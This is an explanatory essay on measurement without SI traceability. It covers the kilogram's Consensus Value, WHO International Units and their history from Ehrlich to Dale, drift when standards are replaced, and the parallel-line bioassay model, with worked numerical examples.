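# Conventional Units and Biological Reference Standards: Measurement Without SI Traceability, and the Comparison with AI Capability Scores

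## What SI traceability requires and why some quantities lack it

Most science, industry and trade reports measurements in the International System of Units (SI), which includes the kilogram, metre and second, but some quantities are measured in units outside it. The label on a vial of heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, gives the strength in International Units, which are based on a stored sample that the World Health Organization (WHO) has established as the standard. The certificate for a steel part may give a Rockwell hardness, a number obtained by pressing an indenter into the metal according to a written procedure. No calculation from first principles converts either number to SI units. A conventional unit is one that people define by agreeing on a sample or procedure, without deriving it from SI units.

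Results in units without SI traceability can still carry stated uncertainties, and laboratories on different continents can compare them, so metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, do not regard these units as guesswork. The missing traceability is easiest to understand by comparison with an ordinary measurement that has it.

### A weighing, from the shop counter to the Planck constant

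A grocer weighs coffee beans and reads 0.500 kg on the scale. The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure, fully specified. Here it is the mass of the beans without the bag, at their current moisture content. Weighing the beans and bag together gives a valid result for a different measurand. The unit, the kilogram, is the agreed amount against which the grocer expresses the result, and it does not determine the measurand. The SI Brochure (*Le Système international d'unités*, 2019), the official handbook of the SI from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), warns against using the unit alone to specify the quantity. Heat capacity and entropy, for example, are different quantities with the same unit, the joule per kelvin.

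The grocer can trust the scale only because a technician once put a known weight on it and noted how far off the reading was. This is a calibration, a comparison with something whose value is already known. The technician's weight got its value from a better weight in a calibration laboratory, and that one from a national metrology institute, which maintains a country's measurement standards. These comparisons form a calibration chain, and whatever is at the top of the chain is the reference. Each comparison adds some uncertainty. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if a weight has an uncertainty of 20 µg and comparing a copy with it contributes 15 µg, the copy has an uncertainty of 25 µg.

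Until 2019 the reference at the top of this chain was a platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype of the Kilogram, whose mass was one kilogram by definition, with zero uncertainty. Since 20 May 2019 the kilogram has been defined by fixing the Planck constant, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency, at exactly 6.626 070 15 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Laboratories link this constant to a physical object through realization experiments. CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), from the international committee responsible for mass, describes the two main techniques. A Kibble balance balances an object's weight against an electromagnetic force that depends on the Planck constant. The X-ray crystal density method adds up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

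When the institutes compared these experiments, some results differed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed, so the size of a kilogram would have depended on which institute supplied it. Since 2021 they have based their calibrations on an agreed average, the Consensus Value. Ten institutes took part in the latest comparison, according to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March 2026* (2026). CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) reports that the last three comparisons put the old prototype at 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 µg below one kilogram, with a mean of 14.9 µg. The value in force since 2023 was 7 µg below, so adopting the mean would have meant a change of about 8 µg. The committee may limit any single change to 5 µg to keep the world's mass scale stable, and it chose a value 12 µg below one kilogram, about 3 µg short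 of the measured mean, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg.

Averaging the results of the realization experiments doesn't make the kilogram a conventional unit, though the resemblance is closer than one might expect. The experiments are all meant to realize the same definition, which doesn't depend on any of them, so a disagreement between them is evidence of an error that researchers can look for. The committee intends to drop the average once the experiments agree. No such check is possible when a stored object is the definition. If the old cylinder had lost a little metal, its mass would still have been exactly one kilogram, and the measured mass of everything else would have increased slightly.

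A unit can belong to the SI even if a stored object defines it, as a metal cylinder defined the kilogram from the founding of the SI in 1960 until 2019. But mass has two properties that biological activity lacks. A balance can compare the masses of two objects whatever they are made of, and the equations of physics relate mass to other quantities, such as force and energy.

### What traceability demands

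The International Vocabulary of Metrology, written by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *metrological traceability* as a property of a measurement result. A result has this property when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to a reference and each calibration contributes to the measurement uncertainty. The property belongs to the result, not to an instrument or a laboratory. A shop scale that has never been calibrated may display kilograms, but its readings are not traceable to any reference.

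Metrological traceability requires a reference, and JCGM allows three kinds: the definition of a unit through its practical realization, a measurement procedure, or a measurement standard, which may be a physical sample. In JCGM's vocabulary, SI traceability is the special case where the reference is the definition of an SI unit. A heparin result that a laboratory has linked step by step to the WHO sample, with an uncertainty at each step, satisfies the general definition as fully as the grocer's reading does. ISO 17511, a standard for clinical chemistry, classifies such chains by the reference at the top.

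JCGM also requires the specification of the reference to include when that reference was used to set up the chain. The recent history of the kilogram shows why this is useful. NIST, the national metrology institute of the United States, has asked mass laboratories to say in their traceability statements that, from 1 March 2026, their results are based on the new Consensus Value. Without this statement, two certificates for the same weight, issued a month apart, can differ by 5 µg with no visible cause.

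The definitions above come from the vocabulary's third edition, available as OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012). In January 2026 the committee sent a draft fourth edition to its member organizations for a six-month vote. According to the minutes, JCGM's *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology 28th Meeting* (2026), the committee's two working groups could not agree on whether to redefine measurement uncertainty as the "doubt about the value of the measurand" that remains after a measurement. The draft kept the old definition.

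Testing and calibration laboratories must meet traceability requirements to be accredited. Clause 6.5 of the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to ensure that its results are traceable to the SI. When this "is not technically possible", the laboratory must demonstrate traceability to another appropriate reference, such as the certified value of a reference material from a competent producer, or the results of a reference procedure, a specified method or a consensus standard. The method or standard must be clearly described, users must accept its results as "fit for their intended use", and suitable comparisons must support it. A joint declaration by BIPM, OIML, ILAC and ISO, four international bodies for metrology, accreditation and standards, repeats the rule and gives hardness scales and WHO reference standards as examples. These conditions concern documentation,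 acceptance and agreement between laboratories rather than constants of nature, so any field can in principle meet them.

Measurements in non-SI units can still be traceable to the SI. The inch, the litre and the electronvolt each convert to an SI unit by a known factor, so a length in inches is as traceable as a length in metres. The International Unit has no general conversion factor. BIPM's *Updated SI Brochure clarifies the status of non-SI units* (2026) announced the latest revision of the SI Brochure in June. The revision makes explicit for the first time that non-SI units "do not hold any special status within the SI", and it lists more of them with their conversion coefficients.

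### Three reasons for a missing path

SI traceability requires an equation that links the quantity being measured to the SI's defining constants. The SI Brochure lets anyone realize a unit using any equation of physics that makes this link. The Kibble balance works because physicists can write down every step from the Planck constant to the force on the pan. For quantities that lack SI traceability, nobody can write down the corresponding steps, for at least three reasons.

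The substance may be a variable mixture, or it may act by a mechanism that nobody understands well enough. Heparin, which manufacturers extract from pig intestine, consists of sugar chains of many lengths, and two batches of equal mass can differ in how strongly they inhibit clotting.

A quantity may also be defined only by the procedure used to measure it. Rockwell hardness, for example, is the number obtained with a prescribed indenter, forces and holding times, so a different indenter would measure a different quantity rather than give a better estimate of the same one.

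In other cases, nobody has agreed on what to measure. Two laboratories may both report a patient's "antibody level" against a virus when one measures all antibodies that bind to the virus and the other measures only those that block infection. Their results then differ even though neither laboratory has made a mistake.

These reasons are easy to confuse because they all lead to results that differ between laboratories and do not convert into SI units, but they need different remedies. When the substance is a variable mixture, laboratories need a shared sample. When a procedure defines the quantity, they need a tighter procedure. When the measurand is unsettled, people need to decide what they are measuring. Until they do, a shared sample or a stricter protocol only helps them agree on a number whose meaning is still open.

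### What the SI Brochure says about biological effects

Section 2.3.5 of the SI Brochure, on units for biological and physiological effects, lists four SI units that include physiological weighting factors: the candela, the lumen, the lux and the sievert. To find the dose equivalent *H* in sieverts, physicists measure the absorbed dose *D*, the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of matter, and multiply it by a numerical quality factor *Q*, which represents the biological effectiveness of that type of radiation at that energy, so *H* = *QD*. A quantity that involves biological effects can therefore have an SI unit when those effects are expressed as an agreed number that multiplies a physical quantity.

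This method does not work for certain substances used in medical diagnosis and therapy. According to the SI Brochure, their biological activity "cannot yet be defined in terms of the units of the SI" because the mechanism of the effect is not understood well enough "for it to be quantifiable in terms of physico-chemical parameters". There is therefore no physical quantity to multiply by a weighting factor. Because these substances are important for health, WHO "has taken responsibility for defining WHO International Units (IU)", which the Brochure recognizes although they are outside the SI.

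The passage on WHO has this wording in the August 2024 version. The change list in BIPM's *The International System of Units* (2019), which runs to the June 2026 version, includes later changes concerning the dalton, the binary prefixes and widely used non-SI units, but none to that passage.

### "Not yet" or "never"

The official texts differ slightly on whether quantities that lack SI traceability will one day have it. The Brochure says "cannot yet". The joint declaration says "not yet feasible" in its main text, but a footnote allows for cases where SI traceability is "not possible, or not yet possible". ISO/IEC 17025 says only "not technically possible", without indicating whether that could change. The footnote is the most accurate, because whether a quantity can become traceable depends on why it isn't now.

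When a quantity lacks SI traceability because its mechanism is not understood, it is fair to say that it is not traceable yet. Insulin is a precedent. In the 1920s physicians could dose it only by its effect on laboratory animals, but chemists now make it as a single known molecule and weigh it. This changed the measurand from biological activity to mass. Milligrams of insulin are traceable to the kilogram, but the power to lower blood sugar is not. Mass can stand in for activity only as long as equal masses have equal effects, which has to be shown again for each modified form of the hormone. Traceability is harder to achieve for a mixture like heparin. Complete chemical analysis of a batch would give its composition in SI units, but predicting its effect would still require a formula that depends on progress in physiology, not just chemistry.

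Quantities defined by a measurement procedure can never become SI-traceable, for logical reasons. The forces and depths in a Rockwell test can each be SI-traceable, but the rule that turns them into a hardness number is a convention, so there is no underlying fact for a longer calibration chain to reach. Engineers could replace Rockwell hardness with a property that they can express in pascals, the SI unit of pressure and stress, but they would then be measuring something else.

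Better technique cannot settle which quantity people want to measure, and counting can hide the fact that this is unsettled. The SI treats a number of entities, such as cells or molecules, as a quantity with the unit one. The SI Brochure accepts that validated procedures can make such counts formally traceable to the SI, but adds that a clear description of the quantity is "especially important" in these cases. A laboratory may count antibodies carefully and report the result in an SI unit without having defined its measurand, the quantity it intends to measure.

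### What arithmetic the numbers allow

What one may do with a number is a separate question from where it comes from. The usual test is which ways of renumbering the scale would lose no information. Three types of scale matter here.

On a ratio scale, such as mass, zero means none of the quantity, and only the size of the unit can change, so every value *x* may become *ax* for some positive *a*. Changing the unit leaves ratios the same. Four kilograms is twice two kilograms, and it is still twice as much when both are converted to pounds. Sums, differences, means, percentages and statements like "three times as much" are all meaningful.

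An interval scale also has an arbitrary zero, so *x* may become *ax* + *b*. The standard example is temperature in degrees Celsius, which the SI Brochure relates to the kelvin by *t*/°C = *T*/K − 273.15. A rise of 10 °C is also a rise of 10 K, so differences and means make sense, as does the claim that one rise was twice another. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the two temperatures are 293.15 K and 283.15 K, a difference of about 3.5%.

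An ordinal scale gives only an order, so any renumbering that preserves the order is equally valid. With patients' pain ratings from 0 to 5, for example, one can say which rating is higher, find the median and count how many patients report 3 or more. Comparisons of means are unreliable because they can depend on the numbering. If two patients in one ward report 1 and 4, and two in another both report 2, the first ward has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2. If the steps are renumbered so that 2 becomes 4 and 4 becomes 5, which preserves the order, the means become 3 and 4, and the second ward has the higher mean even though the patients' pain is the same.

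Under JCGM's account of traceability, a procedure used as a reference must include a measurement unit only when the quantity is not ordinal. Results on an ordinal scale can therefore be fully traceable even though the differences between them are not meaningful.

Whether a unit is conventional is a poor guide to its type of scale. The kilogram had a ratio scale even when it was defined by a stored cylinder, while Celsius temperature is SI-traceable but does not support ratios. Like the kilogram, the International Unit is meant to support ratios. A doctor who prescribes 10,000 units instead of 5,000 intends to double the dose, and a manufacturer who declares one batch 20% stronger than another is stating a ratio. A stored sample is not enough to justify these claims, because tests must also show that the ratio between the batch and the sample is the same at low and high doses.

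## The International Unit as a fraction of a stored sample

Before the International Unit (IU), laboratories measured biological activity without a stored sample. They defined one unit as the amount of a substance that produced a stated effect in one animal, so anyone with mice or rabbits could use the unit. The units for diphtheria antitoxin and insulin were first defined this way, and both varied with the animals used.

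### Antitoxin and insulin measured in animals

Diphtheria, a bacterial infection of the throat, killed about 60,000 children a year in the German Empire in the late nineteenth century, according to *Diphtheria serum and serotherapy* (Hüntelmann, 2007). To treat it, manufacturers injected horses with rising doses of the bacterium's toxin, bled them, and sold the serum, the clear part of the blood, which neutralises the toxin in a patient. In trials on 220 children in Berlin hospitals in 1894, mortality fell from more than 50% to 23.6%. But the strength of a serum depended on the horse, the toxin and the day of the bleeding, and a doctor could not judge it by looking at the vial. Paul Ehrlich, who worked alongside Emil Behring, the treatment's inventor, tested an early serum from the firm Schering and found it weaker than labelled. From April 1895, pharmacies in Germany could legally sell only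 serum that the state had certified, and the certificate gave its strength in units.

The strength certified for a serum depended on the animals used to define the unit. Hardy (2010), in *Questions of quality*, a history of the Danish State Serum Institute, gives the early definition: one unit was just enough serum to neutralise the smallest dose of toxin that would kill a mouse or guinea pig. If mice in one country survive twice as much toxin as mice in another, one unit of serum in the first country has to neutralise twice as much toxin, so the same vial contains half as many units there. National units did differ in this way. Hardy quotes the historian Karl Jensen, who ranks the French unit above the German and the German above the English, because French mice were "difficult to kill" and English mice were "pure rubbish". The differences were large enough for a commission of the *Lancet*,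 the British medical journal, to conclude in 1896 that the English products did not work.

Insulin had the same problem a generation later. Researchers at the University of Toronto measured the new hormone by how much it lowered a rabbit's blood sugar. According to *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*, they first proposed a unit equal to the amount that lowers the blood sugar of a healthy 2 kg rabbit by 45%. In December 1922 the university's Insulin Committee described the original unit as the amount that lowers it *to* 0.045% within four hours and causes symptoms. The two definitions require the same fall only in a rabbit that starts at about 0.08%. A rabbit that starts at 0.12% has to lose more than 60% of its blood sugar to meet the second. *Evolution of insulin therapy* gives a third definition, in which one unit lowers the blood sugar *by* 2.5 millimoles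 per litre. This equals 0.045%, but as the size of the fall instead of its end point.

The committee also thought the rabbit unit was too large for prescribing, because patients on small doses would have needed fractions of it. It set the clinical unit at about one fifth of the rabbit unit. In July 1923 a League of Nations meeting in Edinburgh set the clinical unit at one third. If both fractions refer to the same rabbit unit, as they seem to, the clinical unit grew by about two thirds in seven months. Even with one agreed definition, two rabbit colonies could have given different units, as national strains of mice had for antitoxin.

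### Ehrlich's stored serum

Ehrlich had published a remedy in 1897. According to *The Role of Reference Materials in the Research and Development*, a review mainly about haemorrhagic fever viruses, he traced the inconsistent antitoxin results to the varying strength of the toxin that laboratories used in their tests. So he set aside one antitoxin preparation as a standard and expressed the strength of every other serum relative to it. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, date the concept of biological standardisation from his paper.

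The comparison works because a fault in the toxin or the animals affects both sera. If one unit of the stored serum neutralises 0.8 ml of a laboratory's toxin, and 0.02 ml of a new serum neutralises the same amount, the new serum contains 50 units per millilitre. If a second laboratory's toxin is half as strong, one unit of the stored serum neutralises 1.6 ml, but so does 0.02 ml of the new serum, and the result is still 50. Differences in how well the mice resist the toxin cancel in the same way. This requires that the two sera differ only in strength, a condition called parallelism.

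Ehrlich's system had three interlocking parts, according to *International health work* (2011), a history of the League of Nations Health Organisation: the preparation, the unit and the method of assay, or test. It also needed a laboratory to keep the preparation stable and make it available to others. Until 1914, Ehrlich's institute in Frankfurt did this, and laboratories abroad accepted his preparation as the standard for diphtheria antitoxin.

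The First World War made the arrangement impossible, and several new units and tests for diphtheria and tetanus came into use. Armies needed tetanus antitoxin for the wounded and bought it from every country that could make it. Hardy reports that one German tetanus unit equalled 67 American units, or around 3,000 French ones. From October 1914 the British army gave each wounded man 500 units. A doctor who was told to give 500 American units and gave 500 French units instead would have injected about a forty-fifth of the intended dose. René Gautier, secretary of the League's commission on biological standards, later claimed that a single standard would have prevented many deaths. Gautier had an interest in defending the League's programme, and the passage Hardy quotes gives no number of deaths, but the ratios make his claim plausible.

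In December 1921 Thorvald Madsen, the head of the Danish institute and president of the League's Health Committee, brought scientists from both sides of the war to a conference. Sizaret (1988), in *Evolution of activities in international biological standardization*, places this first meeting in London. The delegates made Madsen's institute in Copenhagen the new caretaker, and a London laboratory later took on vitamins and hormones. By 1935 the League's commission had set 29 international standards, and in 1937 it announced that 31 countries had officially adopted its units. The work passed to WHO, whose Expert Committee on Biological Standardization dates from 1947, according to *Applying the science of measurement to biology*. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, now supplies more than 450 WHO standards, according to its *100 years of protecting patients through biological standards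 for medicines*.

### Dale in Edinburgh

At the Edinburgh meeting that adjusted the rabbit unit, Henry Dale, a pharmacologist at Britain's Medical Research Council, argued against having a rabbit unit at all. Two months earlier he had raised the need for insulin standards with J. J. R. Macleod, the physiologist who led the Toronto work (Dale, 1923, *Letter to Macleod 24/05/1923*). A. F. Bristow of the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), the British laboratory that produces most WHO standards, quotes Dale's own account of the meeting in a lecture, *Units and traceability in biological reference materials*. By this account, Dale told the meeting that it was "complete nonsense" to define a unit by the reactions of a limited number of animals. He said the only sensible course was to obtain the remedy in a perfectly stable form and define the unit as a fixed quantity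 of that sample, leaving the method of measurement open to endless improvement. Macleod agreed that this would be ideal but doubted that anyone could make insulin dry and stable. Dale then took a small tube of dry insulin from his waistcoat pocket and rolled it across the table to him.

Dale tells the story to his own advantage. *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)* reports that the meeting approved Toronto's rabbit definition of the physiological unit. Both accounts can be right, because a new sample has to be assigned an initial value, and in 1923 only the rabbit unit could provide one. The regulator dates the first international insulin standard to 1925, and the League of Nations Health Organisation's *The Biological standardisation of insulin* (1926) describes how chemists prepared it and how the League defined the unit.

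Bristow sums up Dale's position in three principles. The unit should be arbitrary rather than absolute, measurements should be traceable to a physical standard, and the unit should not depend on any method of measurement. An International Unit is therefore the activity in a stated fraction of the current International Standard. When a substance has no previous standard, the WHO committee assigns an arbitrary number of IU to each ampoule of the first standard. If that number is 100, one IU is the activity in a hundredth of an ampoule.

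### Where the principles come under strain

An arbitrary unit is harder to justify once chemists can weigh the substance. Human growth hormone is a protein of 191 amino acids and 3,087 atoms, and chemists know its structure. The first International Standard for it, coded 80/505, contained hormone purified from human pituitary glands. Laboratories tested it in animals, in cells and with antibodies, and WHO assigned it the mean of all the results, 4.4 IU per ampoule. For the second standard, sixteen laboratories used one specified form of liquid chromatography, which separates the components of a mixture, and reported the content in milligrams. Their results ran from 1.82 to 2.02 mg, with a mean of 1.93 mg. That is very close agreement for a biological substance, and it might suggest that the IU is needed only until chemical methods are good enough to replace it.

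Bristow disagrees, arguing that greater precision does not make a unit superior. He was responding to a draft of ISO 17511 that seemed to him to rank SI units above International Units. Many biological substances circulate in both active and inactive forms. A mass measurement may count both, while the patient's condition depends only on the active form, so a less precise measurement in International Units can be more useful. He also does not regard mass as absolute for large molecules. If an enzyme has cut some of the protein chains, a method that sorts molecules by size will detect the damage but one that counts amino acids will not, so the two will report different amounts of intact hormone. Even the figure of 1.93 mg was valid only for material that had also passed a list of identity tests, including one for biological activity.

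His argument is strongest for blood samples. In a vial of pure manufactured hormone, nearly all the molecules should be alike, so mass and activity rarely diverge and weighing has the advantage. Insulin has largely moved to measurement by mass. *Evolution of insulin therapy* gives one IU as 34.7 µg of pure human insulin, or about 28.8 IU per milligram, although doctors still prescribe in units.

An International Unit depends on the physical existence of its standard, so if every ampoule were destroyed, nobody could realize the unit. The kilogram doesn't have this weakness, because laboratories could replace every silicon sphere in the world and recover the same unit. In practice, losing an International Standard would do less harm, because NIBSC tells laboratories to use WHO standards only to calibrate secondary standards, which national authorities and manufacturers keep in their own stores.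 The unit's survival would then depend on these secondary standards, even though they are not part of its definition. The WHO committee could calibrate a new sample against them and get an IU of nearly the old size, but the extra comparison would add error, and nobody could check the result against the original.

Slow decay is harder to notice than a fire. If every ampoule lost a tenth of its activity, the unit would by definition shrink by a tenth too, and an unchanged batch of medicine would seem 11% stronger. NIBSC freeze-dries its standards where possible, stores them at controlled temperatures, monitors their stability and asks users to report signs of deterioration. WHO sets no expiry dates, and a standard keeps its assigned value until WHO withdraws or amends it.

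Ehrlich's system had standardised both the sample and the method. Dale's third principle left the method open, and two methods can disagree. Glenny, Pope and colleagues took twelve samples of antitoxin serum from one horse between October 1923 and March 1924 and measured each in two ways. One method used animals, and its unit matched Ehrlich's and the official standards in Frankfurt and Washington. The other used laboratory glassware and toxins that the researchers had standardised against one Ehrlich unit of an antitoxin of their choice. Both methods therefore went back to the same unit, yet the sample of 14 January 1924 had 300 units by the animal test and 150 by the glassware test. The ratio of the animal result to the glassware result ranged from 2.2 to 3.3 in 1923 and from 2.0 to 2.3 in early 1924, so no fixed conversion factor could have reconciled the two methods.

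The principle holds in a narrower form than Dale's phrasing suggests. The stored sample contains the same number of units whichever method a laboratory uses, because that number is fixed by definition, but two methods may find different numbers in another sample. NIBSC states that the contents of the ampoule define the IU and that the unit *usually* does not depend on the method. Before each new standard, many laboratories test the candidate in a collaborative study to determine whether one sample and one unit will serve all the methods in use.

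### When a standard runs out

Laboratories use up ampoules, so every standard eventually needs a replacement. In the procedure NIBSC describes, laboratories in several countries measure a candidate replacement directly against the old standard while some of it remains. WHO then gives the candidate a value in IU based on their consensus, so that one IU represents as nearly as possible the same activity as before. The new ampoule can contain a different number of units from the old one.

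The pituitary gland releases thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) to control the thyroid, and doctors measure TSH in blood to diagnose thyroid disease. TSH is a two-part protein with variable sugar and sulphate groups attached, and Bristow sees no possibility of stating the content of a TSH standard in SI units. The standard coded 68/38 contained 150 thousandths of an International Unit (150 mIU) per ampoule. Laboratories measured its replacement, 80/558, against it and found 37 mIU per ampoule with an uncertainty of ±21%, or about 29 to 45 mIU. The spread came partly from the imprecision of each test and partly from consistent differences between kinds of test. WHO assigned the new ampoule a value of 37 mIU, with no uncertainty.

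Leaving the ±21% out of the assigned value is sound as far as it goes, though to a physicist it looks like discarding data. Until the changeover, one mIU was the activity in 1/150 of an ampoule of 68/38. Afterwards it was the activity in 1/37 of an ampoule of 80/558. An ampoule of 80/558 therefore contains exactly 37 mIU by definition, just as the old metal cylinder had a mass of exactly one kilogram. The ±21% describes how the ampoule relates to the earlier unit, which no longer exists because 68/38 is no longer a standard. In Bristow's account the old unit "ceases to exist" and the new standard re-establishes it. NIBSC likewise holds that the replacement IU is not formally traceable to the first standard, so it carries no uncertainty from the comparison. Bristow also rejects calibrating with a single method to shrink the ±21%, because the laboratories would agree more closely but on a figure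 that contained that method's bias.

The objection is that people who use the new unit still rely on results and limits from the old one. Suppose that a patient's blood contained 4.0 mIU of TSH per litre before the changeover and has not changed since. If the new ampoule really contained 37 of the old units, the result is still 4.0. If it contained 45, each new unit is about 1.2 times the size of an old one, and the same blood gives 3.3. If it contained 29, the blood gives 5.1. A clinic that treats patients above 4.5, a limit it worked out in the old units, would treat this patient only in the last case. The value 37 was chosen to keep the unit the same size, and the ±21% describes the uncertainty about whether it did.

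Each position is right for a different kind of comparison. Two laboratories that measure TSH today against 80/558 do not need the ±21% to compare their results, because it affects both equally and cancels. Anyone who compares results from before and after the changeover, or applies an old clinical limit to a new result, does need it. WHO's practice serves the first group well. The figure is public, since WHO publishes reports of many collaborative studies with the results from every laboratory, but it is not reported with the unit, and a doctor reading "mIU per litre" has no reason to look for it. Clinical laboratories could name the TSH standard used for each result, as NIST asks mass laboratories to name the Consensus Value. The value of 37 would then need no error bar of its own.

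### How drift accumulates

Each replacement may make the unit slightly larger or smaller, and the next replacement starts from that new size. If the relative errors of *n* replacements are *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ, the latest unit is (1 + *e*₁)(1 + *e*₂)…(1 + *e*ₙ) times the size of the first, or about one plus the sum of the errors when they are small. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation *s*, their variances add, so the total has a standard deviation of *s*√*n*. Five replacements with a standard deviation of 5% each give 5% × √5, or about 11%. The errors may cancel, and the most likely outcome is still little change, but roughly one such unit in three would end up more than 11% from its original size.

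Assuming the errors are independent is optimistic. If each new batch is purer than the last, and the usual tests overrate purer material, the errors all have the same sign and compound.

| Replacements | Independent errors of 5% | Errors of 5%, all upward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 11% | 28% |
| 10 | 16% | 63% |

The procedure does not correct drift in the unit, because laboratories compare each new sample only with its predecessor. A direct comparison of the fifth replacement with the original would have an error of about 5% instead of 11%, but it would require ampoules of the original, and standards are usually replaced because their ampoules are running out. The regulator still preserves a vial of the first insulin standard, but one vial allows few tests, and laboratories would first have to show that it had kept its strength after a century. Mass provides a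 better check where it is available. If a future study of pure human insulin found 30 IU per milligram instead of 28.8, the insulin unit would have shrunk by about 4%.

Neither Bristow nor NIBSC gives a measured figure for the drift of any unit across a series of replacements, so the 11% only illustrates the arithmetic. The insulin unit did grow by two thirds in 1923, but that was a deliberate decision. The wartime tetanus units differed by factors of 67 and 3,000, but they were separate national units that had not drifted apart from a shared one. The TSH changeover is the closest case, but its ±21% shows only how large a shift could have gone undetected in one step, not that one took place. Judging by the tetanus figures, even an IU that drifted badly would be much better than having no common sample.

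### A new test for an old unit

In October 2025 WHO's expert committee recommended adopting WHO's *Guidelines on the replacement or removal of animal tests* (2025), which covers the quality control of biological products. When the insulin unit was defined by an effect on rabbits, giving up rabbits would have abolished the unit. With a stored sample, a manufacturer can stop using animals and keep the IU. The laboratory runs the new test on both the batch and the standard, or a secondary standard calibrated against it. It then calculates the ratio between them and labels the batch in IU as before. It also has to show, on a range of batches, that the old and new tests give the same ratio. If a manufacturer drops an animal test without replacing it, the stored sample is unaffected, but the batch no longer has a potency measured by that test, and confidence in the batch has to come from other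 evidence.

The IU had already been through one such change. Hormone laboratories in the 1920s worked with crude tissue extracts and live animals. Chemists later purified the hormones, and immunoassays, which measure how strongly antibodies bind to a substance, replaced many of the animal tests. Laboratories calibrated the immunoassays with WHO standards, including both TSH standards, 68/38 and 80/558. The unit kept its name but no longer measured quite the same thing. An antibody may bind to a damaged hormone molecule that no longer affects the thyroid, and an immunoassay then counts the molecule in full, while an animal test would have counted it little or not at all. The two tests give the same ratio between a batch and the standard only if the batch and the standard contain the same proportion of damaged molecules. If a later batch contains more of them, a manufacturer using an immunoassay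 can label it with the same number of units even though the medicine is weaker.

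## Relative potency and the parallelism condition

A laboratory calculates the number of International Units (IU) on a vial by multiplying the units in the standard by the relative potency of its own batch. It takes the units in the standard as given and measures only the relative potency, which is the ratio of the dose of the standard to the dose of the batch that gives the same response. If 1 ml of the batch has the same effect as 1.4 ml of the standard, its relative potency is 1.4, and if the standard has 10 IU per millilitre, the batch has 14. The label can carry a single number only if the ratio is the same at every level of response, which is called the parallelism condition.

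### What the standard cancels

A biological assay, or bioassay, measures what a substance does to living material, such as how much weight rats gain after injections of growth hormone. The gain depends on the rats as well as the hormone. According to *Design and Analysis of Biological Assays*, a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), the American book of quality standards for medicines, the average response can differ between laboratories and, within one laboratory, from one occasion to the next. Another USP chapter, *Design and Development of Biological Assays*, also lists cells, instruments and reagents as causes of variation. Both chapters address this variation by testing the standard alongside the sample.

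Changes in the sensitivity of the cells then cancel, as differences between toxins and mice did for Ehrlich's antitoxin. If an instrument reads 10% high all day, two doses with equal effects still give equal readings. The laboratory doesn't need to measure either disturbance, or even know that it happened. USP notes that in many bioassays the EC50, the concentration that gives half of the maximum effect, varies much more between runs than the relative potency does.

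The ratio is robust because the laboratory only has to recognise when two doses have the same effect. Any renumbering of the responses that preserves their order leaves matching doses matched, so even an ordinal response could in principle support a ratio scale for potency. The ratio is between doses, which the laboratory measures in millilitres or milligrams.

A disturbance cancels only if it affects both preparations equally. PMDA's *Bioassays*, guidance in Japan's national pharmacopoeia, warns that responses can change gradually across a plastic test plate even when every well gets the same treatment. If a laboratory always put the standard on the left and the sample on the right, this gradient would bias its estimate of the sample's potency. A mistake in diluting the sample doesn't cancel either, nor does the effect of another ingredient in the sample on the cells.

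### The parallel-line model

In most bioassays the response follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of the dose, flat at very low and very high doses and nearly straight in between. USP puts the straight part at about 20% to 80% of the full range of response. There the standard follows the line

*y* = *a*ₛ + *b* log *x*

where *x* is the dose and *y* the response. With logarithms to base 10, the slope *b* is the rise in response for each tenfold increase in dose.

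Now suppose that the test preparation contains the same active substance but is ρ times as strong. A dose *x* of it has the same effect as a dose ρ*x* of the standard, so its response is

*y* = *a*ₛ + *b* log(ρ*x*) = (*a*ₛ + *b* log ρ) + *b* log *x*

This is another line with the same slope and a new intercept, *a*ₜ = *a*ₛ + *b* log ρ. Solving for ρ gives the formula in USP's *Analysis of Biological Assays*:

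log ρ = (*a*ₜ − *a*ₛ) / *b*

A difference in strength moves the line sideways by log ρ but cannot tilt it.

For example, let the standard follow *y* = 30 + 20 log *x* and the test preparation *y* = 33 + 20 log *x*. The intercepts differ by 3, so log ρ is 3/20 = 0.15 and ρ is 1.41. If the standard contains 10 IU per millilitre, the test preparation contains 14.1. On a day when every response is 5 higher, the intercepts are 35 and 38 and still differ by 3. If every response doubles, the difference is 6 and the slope is 40, so log ρ is still 0.15.

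The precision of the result also depends on the slope. An error of 1 in the intercept difference changes the potency by about 12% when the slope is 20 and by about 26% when it is 10. An assay in which the response hardly changes with dose therefore gives imprecise potency estimates, even if the standard is good.

Laboratories can also fit the whole S-shaped curve, usually with an equation with four parameters: the lower plateau, the upper plateau, the steepness and the EC50. Parallel curves share the plateaus and the steepness, and the relative potency is the EC50 of the standard divided by the EC50 of the test preparation. USP says a straight line may be good enough for releasing batches but generally prefers the whole curve for studying stability or a change in manufacturing. Two preparations can have curves that are parallel in the middle but reach different upper plateaus, so no dose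 of the one with the lower maximum effect can match the strongest effect of the other.

### Lines that cross

In this example, the standard is the same, but the test preparation follows *y* = 33 + 25 log *x*, which has a steeper slope. The table gives the doses that produce equal responses, with the parallel example for comparison.

| Response | Dose of standard | Dose of parallel test | Ratio | Dose of steeper test | Ratio |
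|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 10 | 7.08 | 1.41 | 4.79 | 2.09 |
| 70 | 100 | 70.8 | 1.41 | 30.2 | 3.31 |

The steeper preparation is 2.09 times as strong as the standard at a response of 50 and 3.31 times as strong at 70. The lines cross at a response of 18, and below that the steeper preparation is weaker than the standard. Because the preparation has no single potency, none of these ratios is a better estimate than the others.

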